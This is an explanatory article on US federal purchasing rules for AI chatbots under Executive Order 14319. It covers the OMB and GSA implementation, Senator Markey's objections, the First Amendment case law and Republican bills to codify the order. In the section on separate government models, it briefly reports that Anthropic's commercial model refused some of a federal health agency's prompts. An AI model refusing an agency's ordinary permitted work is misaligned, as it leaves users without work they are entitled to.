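# How Congress Has Responded to Federal Purchasing Rules on AI Outputs

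## What do the purchasing rules require, and why did they need no new law?

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions on the outputs of the large language models (LLMs) the US government buys. LLMs are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer prompts in ordinary language. The order tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

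Congress did not vote on these rules. Trump acted as the head of a very large customer, the federal government, and members of Congress have argued about the rules since. Democrats, led by Senator Ed Markey, objected in letters to six AI companies. Republicans introduced bills to codify the order in a statute, which a later president could not revoke alone. Other proposals, some prompted by a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, would limit what agencies may demand from a vendor.

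### The government as a customer

In federal procurement, government agencies buy goods and services under contracts whose terms the government largely sets. A president can steer this purchasing by executive order, a written instruction to the agencies. The 2025 order binds only those agencies, so a company faces the president's condition only as a term in a contract to sell them an LLM.

An agency would need a statute to require every chatbot in the country to be ideologically neutral, and that rule would bind even companies that had never sold the government anything. A purchasing condition binds only the company that signs the contract. If the company breaks the condition, the government can stop using the product, end the contract or bill the company for costs. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale and keep its private customers. In practice, the condition can still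 affect a seller's other customers, since a developer may train one model for everyone and change it to satisfy a federal buyer.

Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, draws the same line between regulating AI and buying it. It says the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" on the private market, but has an "obligation" to avoid buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas.

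Trump signed the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", a stock phrase, and cited no procurement statute. Orders of this kind usually rest on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry out the act. Its stated purpose is an economical and efficient system of government purchasing. President Carter relied on it in 1978 to hold contractors to wage and price guidelines, and a federal appeals court upheld him the next year. Courts have looked for a real connection between the president's condition and economy or efficiency, and several blocked President Biden's 2021 vaccination requirement for contractors' staff. The opening section of Trump's order could support such a connection, because it argues that built-in ideology makes a model's output worse and less accurate, and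 on that reasoning a biased model is a bad purchase.

The documents that carry out the order add little about the president's own authority. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which instructs agencies on the president's behalf, based its memo on the order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing programs, cites statutes, but only on narrower points. The draft contract language in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to two sections of the 1949 act, 40 U.S.C. 501 and 502, to define who may buy through the agency. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, cited section 502 as the authority for opening GSA's contracts to other eligible buyers. He cited 41 U.S.C. 1707 as the statute that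 determines when the agency must publish a change to its rules for public comment.

### What the order demands

The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies that can distort a model's output. It gives three examples without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

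Truth-seeking, the first principle, requires LLMs to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily see them.

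That exception makes neutrality partly a disclosure rule. The order directs OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by being open about ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything), the model's specifications or its test results. Vendors can therefore sell a model that makes ideological judgments if they disclose them, but they cannot meet the truth-seeking requirement through disclosure.

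Trump gave OMB 120 days to issue guidance and told it to allow for technical limits, avoid being too prescriptive and make exceptions as appropriate for national security systems. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. Each new LLM contract had to require compliance with the principles, and agencies were to revise existing contracts where practicable. Under the order, a vendor pays the cost of taking its system out of service if the agency ends the contract because the vendor did not comply after a reasonable period to fix the problem.

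### From the order into contracts

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance as memo M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The memo covers any LLM an agency buys, for any use. It excludes national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there where practicable. It also excludes AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work, and it does not require agencies to apply the principles to models they get under a free, open-source license. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

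Most of the memo is about paperwork. Vought told agencies to collect enough information to judge whether a model complies but, where practicable, to avoid demanding secrets such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). He set no passing score or common test. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The second criticism fits the memo's text, under which agencies "should" amend an existing contract to the extent practicable, at the latest before they extend it.

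Agencies could require more than OMB's memo did. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, lists a mandatory bias testing and mitigation plan among the items a solicitation should include. Under OMB's memo, agencies may request the results of bias tests but don't have to. The department also attached its own contract clause, which applies to subcontractors at every tier. For now, it left out its management and operating contracts, which most of the national laboratories run under.

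GSA's version matters more, because many agencies order through its contracts. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) traces a first draft clause to January 2026. The draft that drew attention appeared on March 6, after what Hayes, Shirley and Timm (2026) called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of standing contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA used the comment process for routine catalog updates, not the formal procedure for making regulations. Companies at first had two weeks to respond.

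The March draft went well beyond the 2025 order. Its any-lawful-use term would have required the contractor to license the AI system to the government "for any lawful Government purpose". The term would have barred the system from refusing to produce an output or perform an analysis on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. If a vendor's policy prohibited certain kinds of surveillance work, for example, its chatbot could not have declined a lawful request for such work on that ground. GSA added that this would not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the clause would also have overridden commercial terms the government had previously agreed to.

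The draft restored the reference to DEI and banned intentional partisan or ideological judgments in outputs. It was stricter than the order in one respect, because it omitted the exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. However, it required only "commercial efforts" to follow the principles.

GSA published a revised draft on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presents it only as a draft clause for comment before a later step, either a deviation or formal rulemaking, although the Federal Register, the government's official journal, filed it under "Proposed Rule". The new draft dropped the any-lawful-use term, a change that EPIC (2026), a privacy group, welcomed. It kept the unbiased AI principles, and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding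 Requirements* identifies them as the one area where the new draft was stricter. The draft also seems to have dropped the phrase "commercial efforts", since Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarizes it as requiring contractors to ensure that an LLM was "developed and monitored" in line with the principles.

GSA's revised AI clause drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), in the trade publication FedScoop. An industry coalition objected that companies reselling or hosting someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. Palantir, a data analytics contractor, asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

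GSA avoided part of that objection on September 28 by issuing the clause as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own acquisition regulation. Its contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it in new contracts from October 19. A deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation. Formal rulemaking with public comment is supposed to follow, but GSA had set no dates for the rulemaking in early October, and no sign of a proposal had emerged by early December.

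Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared from the issued clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions. This requirement is a softer form of the truth-seeking principle, and the clause contains no equivalent duty for the neutrality principle.

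It survives in the government's right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. Contractors must also supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles, although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government's power to suspend an LLM has grown. The June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with performance issues, and the clause now allows it "at any time".

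Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah," which Will (2026) used as her title. Tillipman thought the edits showed how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less comfortable because she could not tell what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Her worry seems fair, since a vendor cannot prepare for a test of something nobody has defined, and GSA's March draft explicitly allowed the government not to disclose its benchmarks and methods.

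The order and the OMB memo still require neutrality despite GSA's edits. The memo applies to each "solicitation or order" for an LLM, so an agency that orders through GSA's catalog still has to include the principles in its own paperwork. Three weeks after GSA cut the neutrality wording, the Pentagon circulated neutrality wording for its own contracts. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) describes an October 20 memo in which John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. Tenaglia attached three templates: a form for choosing how much documentation to demand, language for solicitations, and language for the contract itself. Military buyers may adapt all three to the risk of a given purchase.

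### One vendor's sale

A hypothetical small company, Fernhill, wants to sell a civilian agency a chatbot that answers the public's questions about benefits. Fernhill licenses the underlying model from a large developer and adds its own system prompt and filters.

The agency must ask for four things under the OMB memo:

- an acceptable use policy, usually the developer's
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and test scores
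- guides for users
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles

Because the public will use this chatbot, the agency may well ask for more. It can request details of any training done abroad and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts that pose the same political question from opposite sides. It can also ask whether anyone modified the model to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal government. Fernhill would also have to disclose the prompt and filters it added. The agency can get some of the other information only if the developer cooperates. Vought acknowledged this difficulty and left it to each agency's judgment.

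If the sale runs through GSA, the new clause applies too. Fernhill must tell the government within seven days of a material change that materially increases biased output or makes answers less truthful, and has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Fernhill must also use best efforts to vet its subcontractors.

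Suppose the agency runs its own test and flags some answers as ideological. It can switch the chatbot off that day. If it also finds that Fernhill has broken the contract, and Fernhill refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate for default, because OMB told agencies to label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment". The label could also support a case under the False Claims Act, the main federal statute against fraudulent billing, which allows triple damages for knowing falsehoods that are material to payment. The label would not settle such a case, but a vendor that exaggerated its bias testing would risk liability.

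Fernhill could then have to pay decommissioning costs. The March draft limited these only to "reasonable" costs, but the issued clause caps them at 25% of the affected order, so Fernhill could owe up to $1 million on a $4 million order. It could still sell the same chatbot to any private customer.

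## Why did Democrats object, and does the constitutional argument hold?

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected on the day Trump signed the 2025 order. He wrote to the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI and urged them to fight it. He mainly argued that the government may not use its contracts to push private companies toward political viewpoints. That is largely correct as a statement of law, but it applies poorly to the order, because the order sets terms only for the models the government buys. Markey's case is much stronger if those terms also change what the companies sell to everyone else.

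### The letters of July 23, 2025

Markey (2025) sent nearly identical two-page letters to all six companies. He called the effort "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional" and told them not to become pawns in an attempt to eliminate dissent. He probably wrote before he had seen the final order, since he took the phrase "free from top-down ideological bias" from the AI Action Plan, a White House policy paper published the same day, and noted that the details of the order were still unclear. He therefore did not discuss the order's exceptions, including the one that lets a vendor meet the neutrality requirement through disclosure.

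Markey first disputed the facts, arguing that Republicans mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives. As evidence, he said social media platforms penalize conservative users more often because those users share more misinformation. One study he cited, by Thomas Renault and colleagues, found that X users flagged Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats' posts through the platform's Community Notes program.

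That research is about what people post on social networks, so it has little bearing on how companies train chatbots. "Factually baseless" was also too strong, because at least one of the order's complaints had a real basis, whatever studies show about political slant in models generally. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), an Associated Press report, recounts that Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced images of Black, Asian and Native American Founding Fathers. Google said it had overcorrected for the technology's tendency to favor lighter-skinned people.

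Markey then argued that the order would be unconstitutional even if the bias were real, because Republicans were using state power to change private speech. He made the same objection to congressional investigations of the platforms. He also called the neutrality standard vague and said the companies' federal contracts, some worth billions of dollars, gave them a strong reason to avoid any output that would upset the administration.

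The money was substantial for most of the recipients. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* notes that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each just won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. That is a small sum for Google, but the Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) describes these agreements as a way into larger, multiyear contracts.

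No other Democratic member of Congress seems to have issued a statement specifically about the order in the days after Trump signed it. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, made much the same objection. He told the Associated Press that the order resembled China's approach to disfavored views, though China regulates AI models directly and Trump was taking a "softer but still coercive route" through contracts.

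### Grok's answer about its own training

Markey accused Republicans of a double standard, citing Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 1, 2025, Grok's account on X posted that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right." Markey wrote that congressional Republicans would have opened an investigation if ChatGPT or Gemini had produced a similar statement about the left, but that they were silent about Grok.

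A chatbot's statement about its own training is weak evidence. An LLM produces likely text based on its training data and the user's prompt. It has no memory of the meetings where its developers set their goals, and it may simply repeat what people online say about it. Rewording the question can also produce the opposite answer.

Better evidence appeared after Markey wrote. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarizes tests in which The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to Grok and tracked its answers. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk had also said publicly that he was working to fix Grok's "woke" answers. Markey was probably right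 that xAI was steering its chatbot, although the company had only partial control over the result.

The charge of Republican silence holds up fairly well. The Spokesman-Review reported that in March 2025 House Republicans had demanded information from leading AI developers about whether they had colluded with the Biden administration to suppress right-wing speech. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025) announced in late July that he and 15 colleagues had sent xAI a bipartisan letter about Grok's posts praising Hitler. But that letter was about antisemitism and hate speech, not whether xAI had trained Grok to please conservatives.

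The Grok example is a reason to worry about uneven enforcement, but it is weaker support for Markey's case that the rule itself is unlawful. Although DEI is the only ideology the neutrality principle names, the ban on deliberately building partisan judgments into outputs also applies to right-wing judgments. If xAI had secretly tuned a chatbot for conservatives, it would violate the ban.

### When the government may attach conditions

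No company has a First Amendment right to a federal contract, but the government may not require a company to give up its free speech rights to get one. Lawyers call this limit the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. Although Markey cited no cases, several Supreme Court decisions support parts of his argument.

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and often criticized the county's board. The board ended his contract, and he sued. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, although judges must weigh that speech against the government's interests as a customer.

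*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) is closer to the order because it involved a written condition. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck the condition down, holding that Congress could decide what its program paid for but could not use the money to control what a group said outside the program. The condition did control that speech, because a group that had to profess a belief as its own policy could hardly contradict it when spending its own money.

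In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun rights group, accused New York's financial regulator of threatening insurers to make them cut ties with the group. A unanimous Supreme Court let the case go ahead. The justices held that officials may criticize speech and try to persuade people, but may not use threats of government action to punish or suppress speech.

The main case on the other side is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). The government funded family planning clinics on the condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. The Court upheld the condition 5–4. It reasoned that the government may pay for one activity and not another, and that clinics could still offer abortion counseling through separate programs without federal money.

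Defenders of the order rely on the same reasoning. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, discussed the order a week after the signing on a Lawfare podcast, *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025). He argued that the government may hold views when it speaks, and so may prefer one product over another when it buys tools for its own use. Under this reasoning, OpenAI could still sell a "WokeGPT" to anyone else. He thought the disclosure option made the order even harder to challenge. He called the order "likely constitutional" in a written version excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025).

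Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order was "pretty light touch" because it only asks developers to disclose an ideological agenda. That describes the neutrality principle well enough, but not the truth-seeking one. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also thought the order was unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment, but criticized its undefined terms for giving this and future administrations wide leeway.

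Which case applies to Fernhill, the hypothetical chatbot vendor, depends on what the agency does. If an agency rejects Fernhill's benefits chatbot for giving slanted answers, the agency is choosing a product, and *Rust* favors the agency. If the contract also required Fernhill to remove the same slant from the chatbot it sells to private hospitals, the condition would resemble the one in the AIDS case. If the agency dropped Fernhill because its owner had attacked the order in a newspaper, the owner could rely on *Umbehr*.

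All of this assumes that a chatbot's answers count as the company's speech, which is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. A company could more easily claim protection for choices its staff made, such as the wording of a system prompt.

### Does vagueness make the order unconstitutional?

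Markey's complaint about vagueness has wide support as a policy criticism. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told Axios that neutrality was an impossible standard that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. In comments on GSA's March 2026 draft, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) added that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality in technical terms. They also said the draft contradicted itself by demanding unbiased AI while singling out particular viewpoints as unwelcome. Even Rozenshtein said that no model can be strictly neutral.

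Vagueness is a weaker constitutional objection to a purchasing rule than to a criminal law. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it awarded grants. A criminal law that vague would probably have failed, but the Court tolerated more imprecision when the government was awarding money. It added that the case would be different if officials used subjective criteria to penalize disfavored viewpoints.

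So a vendor would have a better case after an agency had applied the standard unfairly. If agencies rejected chatbots for left-wing slant but ignored equal right-wing slant, the vendor could argue that neutrality was a pretext. The Brennan Center describes another scenario, in which a chatbot's answer offends the administration and goes viral, and officials threaten the developer's contracts until it changes the product. That would be much more like *Vullo* than like an agency comparing bids.

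### What companies sell to everyone else

The hardest question is whether a condition on chatbots sold to the government also affects those sold to private customers. CDT pointed out on signing day that the government cannot use its spending to control contractors' speech outside the contract. The order's text does not do so directly, and it does not tell agencies to avoid companies that also sell non-compliant LLMs to private customers.

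The Brennan Center argued, however, that changes made for agencies would also reach products for the public, so that a student researching climate change would get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets. Rozenshtein expected little of this spillover, saying that a developer can easily give each customer a different system prompt, while steering the underlying model during its initial training is much harder. But he accepted that large effects on ordinary users would support a First Amendment argument. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University was less sure that the spillover would be small, and asked whether companies might change their training data or the later training that shapes a model's values. Such changes would reach every customer unless the company kept two versions of the model.

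Some companies do keep separate versions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a later dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, records that national security agencies have used dedicated models called Claude Gov since March 2025. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model that same year, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then arranged for the agency to use the model in a way that suited its work. Companies can therefore treat government users separately, but a civilian agency may well start with the same product as everyone else.

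Even a large spillover might not be enough to win a lawsuit. In the AIDS case, the government itself required the groups to adopt a policy that applied to everything they did. A company that changes its public chatbot because two versions cost too much has made a business decision, and the government would argue this in court. The company would need to show that officials meant to change the public product and used the threat of losing contracts to do it.

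Some of the order's supporters hoped for wider effects. Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who helped the administration define the problem, wrote in City Journal that the order creates "powerful incentives" for developers to build unbiased models. At the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology. A challenger would quote both remarks, but they fall well short of a threat, and under *Vullo* officials are free to encourage companies.

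### No ruling on the order

The companies showed little interest in the fight Markey wanted. None of the six appears to have answered him publicly, though his letters asked no questions and set no deadline for a reply. When the Associated Press asked them about the order that week, OpenAI said it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the requirements. Microsoft declined to comment. xAI pointed to a statement that praised Trump's AI announcements as a "positive step". Anthropic, Google and Meta did not immediately respond.

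Rozenshtein had predicted that nobody would sue, because a large AI company would not want to take its best potential customer to court. No court appears to have ruled on the order as of early December 2026.

The closest rulings come from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over a different contract term. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar defense contractors from doing business with it, and Anthropic sued.

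Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited *Vullo* to reject the government's claim that speech connected with contract negotiations has no protection. She also distinguished the government's "contractual power", which includes refusing or ending a contract, from its "sovereign power" over the public. She held that a permanent ban across all agencies and a boycott by contractors were sovereign acts, so the more lenient balancing test from *Umbehr* did not apply. She found that the government would have lost under that test too.

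Her reasoning helps a company that the government punishes for criticizing the 2025 order. It helps much less if the company loses a sale because its chatbot fails the neutrality test, since refusing a contract is an ordinary use of contractual power. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. Rozenshtein's position fits that distinction, as he defended the order in 2025 and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026. TPAF (2026), the foundation of the free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance, also backed Anthropic and relied on the AIDS funding case, so Democrats are not alone in making the argument about unconstitutional conditions.

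The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on September 25, in Anthropic's separate challenge to a designation under another procurement statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports the court's view that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not its speech. That reading would weaken a retaliation claim by a company that turned down a neutrality clause. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

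## Why did Republicans back the order, and what would their bills change?

Republicans in Congress who backed the order argued that taxpayers should not pay for politically slanted AI and that a company that dislikes the terms need not sell to the government. Three of them wrote proposals to codify the order. These would stop a later president from revoking the rules without Congress, but they would not settle the First Amendment dispute or define "neutral". No committee appears to have voted on any of the proposals.

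### The case for the order

Representative Jimmy Patronis, a first-term Florida Republican, introduced his bill on August 5, 2025, less than two weeks after Trump signed the order. In statements published by the local outlet Mid Bay News, he said AI designers should remove left-wing bias from their programs or "get out of the business of federal contracting". He also wanted to stop "taxpayer-funded artificial intelligence" from promoting DEI, critical race theory or "transgenderism". Floridian Press' *Patronis Introduces Bill to Keep Government AI Apolitical* (2025) adds that the rule is not meant to regulate private companies' models.

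Patronis's argument fits *Rust v. Sullivan*, the family planning case, but he described a narrower rule than the one in his bill. The order bans partisan judgments of any kind, while Patronis mentioned only those of the left. A company challenging the law could quote him to show that Congress meant to penalize one viewpoint, although courts give a single sponsor's remarks limited weight when the text is even-handed.

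Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming emphasized accuracy more. In her office's announcement, *Congresswoman Harriet Hageman Introduces the FAIR Act to Safeguard Truth and Objectivity* (2025), she said the country must choose between letting technology become "a tool for propaganda" and insisting that it serve the truth. Her cosponsor, Barry Moore of Alabama, accused "tech elites in Silicon Valley" of rewriting history.

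Their main example was Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of racially diverse Founding Fathers that Google later withdrew. Hageman's office also quoted Gemini's defense of the pictures as a "more accurate and inclusive representation" of history. The pictures are much better evidence of what Google intended than that quotation, which is weak evidence for the same reason that Grok's post about its own training was weak evidence for Markey.

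But Hageman's bill, like the order, covers only models that generate "natural-language responses". In the Gemini example, the chatbot passed requests for pictures to a separate image model, Imagen 2. The bill would therefore cover the chatbot that interprets the user's request, but perhaps not the model that draws the picture.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made the most openly partisan case. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the purchasing rule under the heading "Protecting Conservatives" and, in the same list, refers to a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" in AI systems.

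### How slanted are the models?

There is decent evidence that Americans see a left-wing slant in chatbots' answers. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 LLMs to prompts on 30 political topics. They showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans and gathered about 180,000 judgments of which way the answers leaned. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics.

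The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, and respondents rated them as more neutral. This gives the Republican case practical support, because it suggests that a vendor can reduce the perceived slant with an instruction, without retraining the model.

But this study measured whether readers perceived a slant, not whether the answers were accurate. If a true answer about vaccines or election fraud sounds left-wing to most readers, they will rate it as slanted even though it is correct. A vendor could then find the order's two principles in conflict, since making the answer sound neutral might make it less truthful. Markey made roughly this point about social media, where it applied less well than it does here.

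Anthropic tried a different method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. One of its own models graded whether each pair of answers showed equal depth, engagement and quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's two models in 94% and 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

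Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the score does not show which side a model favored. The two results are compatible because a model can treat opposing requests equally well and still lean left when a user asks it a direct question. Patronis was right that many models seemed to tilt left in 2025, but the gap between 97% and 66% suggests that models differ too much to be criticized as a group. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so an agency buying a chatbot today would need new tests.

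### Three ways to write the rule into law

Patronis's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4873* (2025), is the shortest. Its single operative sentence gives the order, as published in the Federal Register, "the force and effect of law". The whole order would become law, including its disclosure option, its allowance for technical limits and its rule that a noncompliant vendor pays decommissioning costs. That also includes the opening section on the dangers of DEI, which imposes no requirements, and the standard closing clause, under which nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court.

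Because the bill copies the executive order whole, Congress would enact a deadline for OMB to issue guidance, even though that deadline passed in November 2025. The bill would not codify OMB's memo itself, which is due to lapse in December 2027. A later OMB director could also replace the memo with much looser guidance and still follow the order's text.

Hageman instead wrote out the rule in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Fair Artificial Intelligence Realization Act of 2025* (2025), or FAIR Act, which requires each agency head to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" four principles. These are the order's two principles, each split in two, with nearly the same wording and the same reference to DEI. The bill also keeps the order's exception for partisan judgments that the user's prompt calls for or that the user can readily see.

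She left out almost everything else. Her bill has no exception for national security systems, although it covers the military departments. It has no disclosure option, no role for OMB and no required contract terms. It also makes no allowance for technical limits. Under its first principle, LLMs "shall be truthful" in answering factual questions, but every LLM sometimes presents false answers as fact. Read literally, the bill might leave agencies unable to buy any LLM, though a court would probably look for a more sensible reading.

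Blackburn's version would put the substance of the order into statute. It is Title XVI of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a 291-page draft on AI policy that she released on March 18, 2026. It would limit agencies to LLMs that follow the unbiased AI principles and give OMB a new deadline for issuing guidance, which the law firm Fox Rothschild puts at 120 days from enactment. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reports that this guidance would make agencies build the principles into their contracts, "with some exceptions". Vendors that broke the terms would pay decommissioning costs, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

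| | H.R. 4873 (Patronis) | H.R. 5315, FAIR Act (Hageman) | Title XVI (Blackburn's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The agencies the order covers | Agency heads, including military departments | Agency heads |
| Exceptions | The order's own, including disclosure and national security | Only judgments the user asks for or can readily see | Some, through OMB's guidance |
| Enforcement | Contract terms; vendor pays decommissioning costs | No contract terms or penalties | Contract terms; vendor pays decommissioning costs |
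| Who interprets | OMB, then courts | Each agency head, then courts | OMB, then courts |
| Who can undo it | Congress, by a new law | Congress, by a new law | Congress, by a new law |

The FAIR Act contains no penalties, but companies that lose federal contracts could still enforce it. They can sue in the Court of Federal Claims if the agency violated a procurement statute. Suppose Fernhill, the hypothetical chatbot vendor, lost a sale to a rival whose model gave slanted answers. Under the FAIR Act, Fernhill could argue that the agency had no power to buy the rival's product. Agencies might then spend a lot of time defending their choice of chatbot against the companies they turned down.

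### What a statute would settle

A president can revoke an executive order on his first day in office, as Trump did with President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. If Congress wrote Trump's 2025 order into law, a later president would need both chambers to vote for repeal to end the rules.

A statute would also remove the doubt about the president's authority. A vendor could argue that ideological neutrality has little to do with economy and efficiency, the goals of the 1949 purchasing act. If Congress itself required neutrality, that argument would no longer apply.

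But a statute would preserve the rule's wording better than its current interpretation. The order and Hageman's bill both refer to ideological dogmas "such as" DEI, so a Democratic administration could decide that skepticism about climate change is another such dogma and reject chatbots that express it. The next Republican president could not simply revoke the rule, because Republicans in Congress would have made it law. An administration that disliked the rule could also leave it largely unenforced by accepting very thin evidence of neutrality.

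Courts would also have more say. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes independently and not defer to an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous. Neither House bill defines "neutral." OMB could still advise agencies on what the word means, but a judge could disagree.

The vague wording might well survive a constitutional challenge, as it did in the arts funding case. The First Amendment question would remain, because Congress has to obey the same limits as the president. In the AIDS funding case, the Court struck down a condition that Congress had written into law.

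### Would the softened GSA clause still comply?

Under Patronis's bill, GSA's September 2026 clause would not be enough on its own, because the executive order calls for contract terms that cover both principles and the clause imposes no duty of neutrality. An agency buying through GSA could add the missing terms to its own purchase order, as OMB's memo already expects. If the bill became law, an agency that forgot to add them would be violating a statute and not just a presidential instruction.

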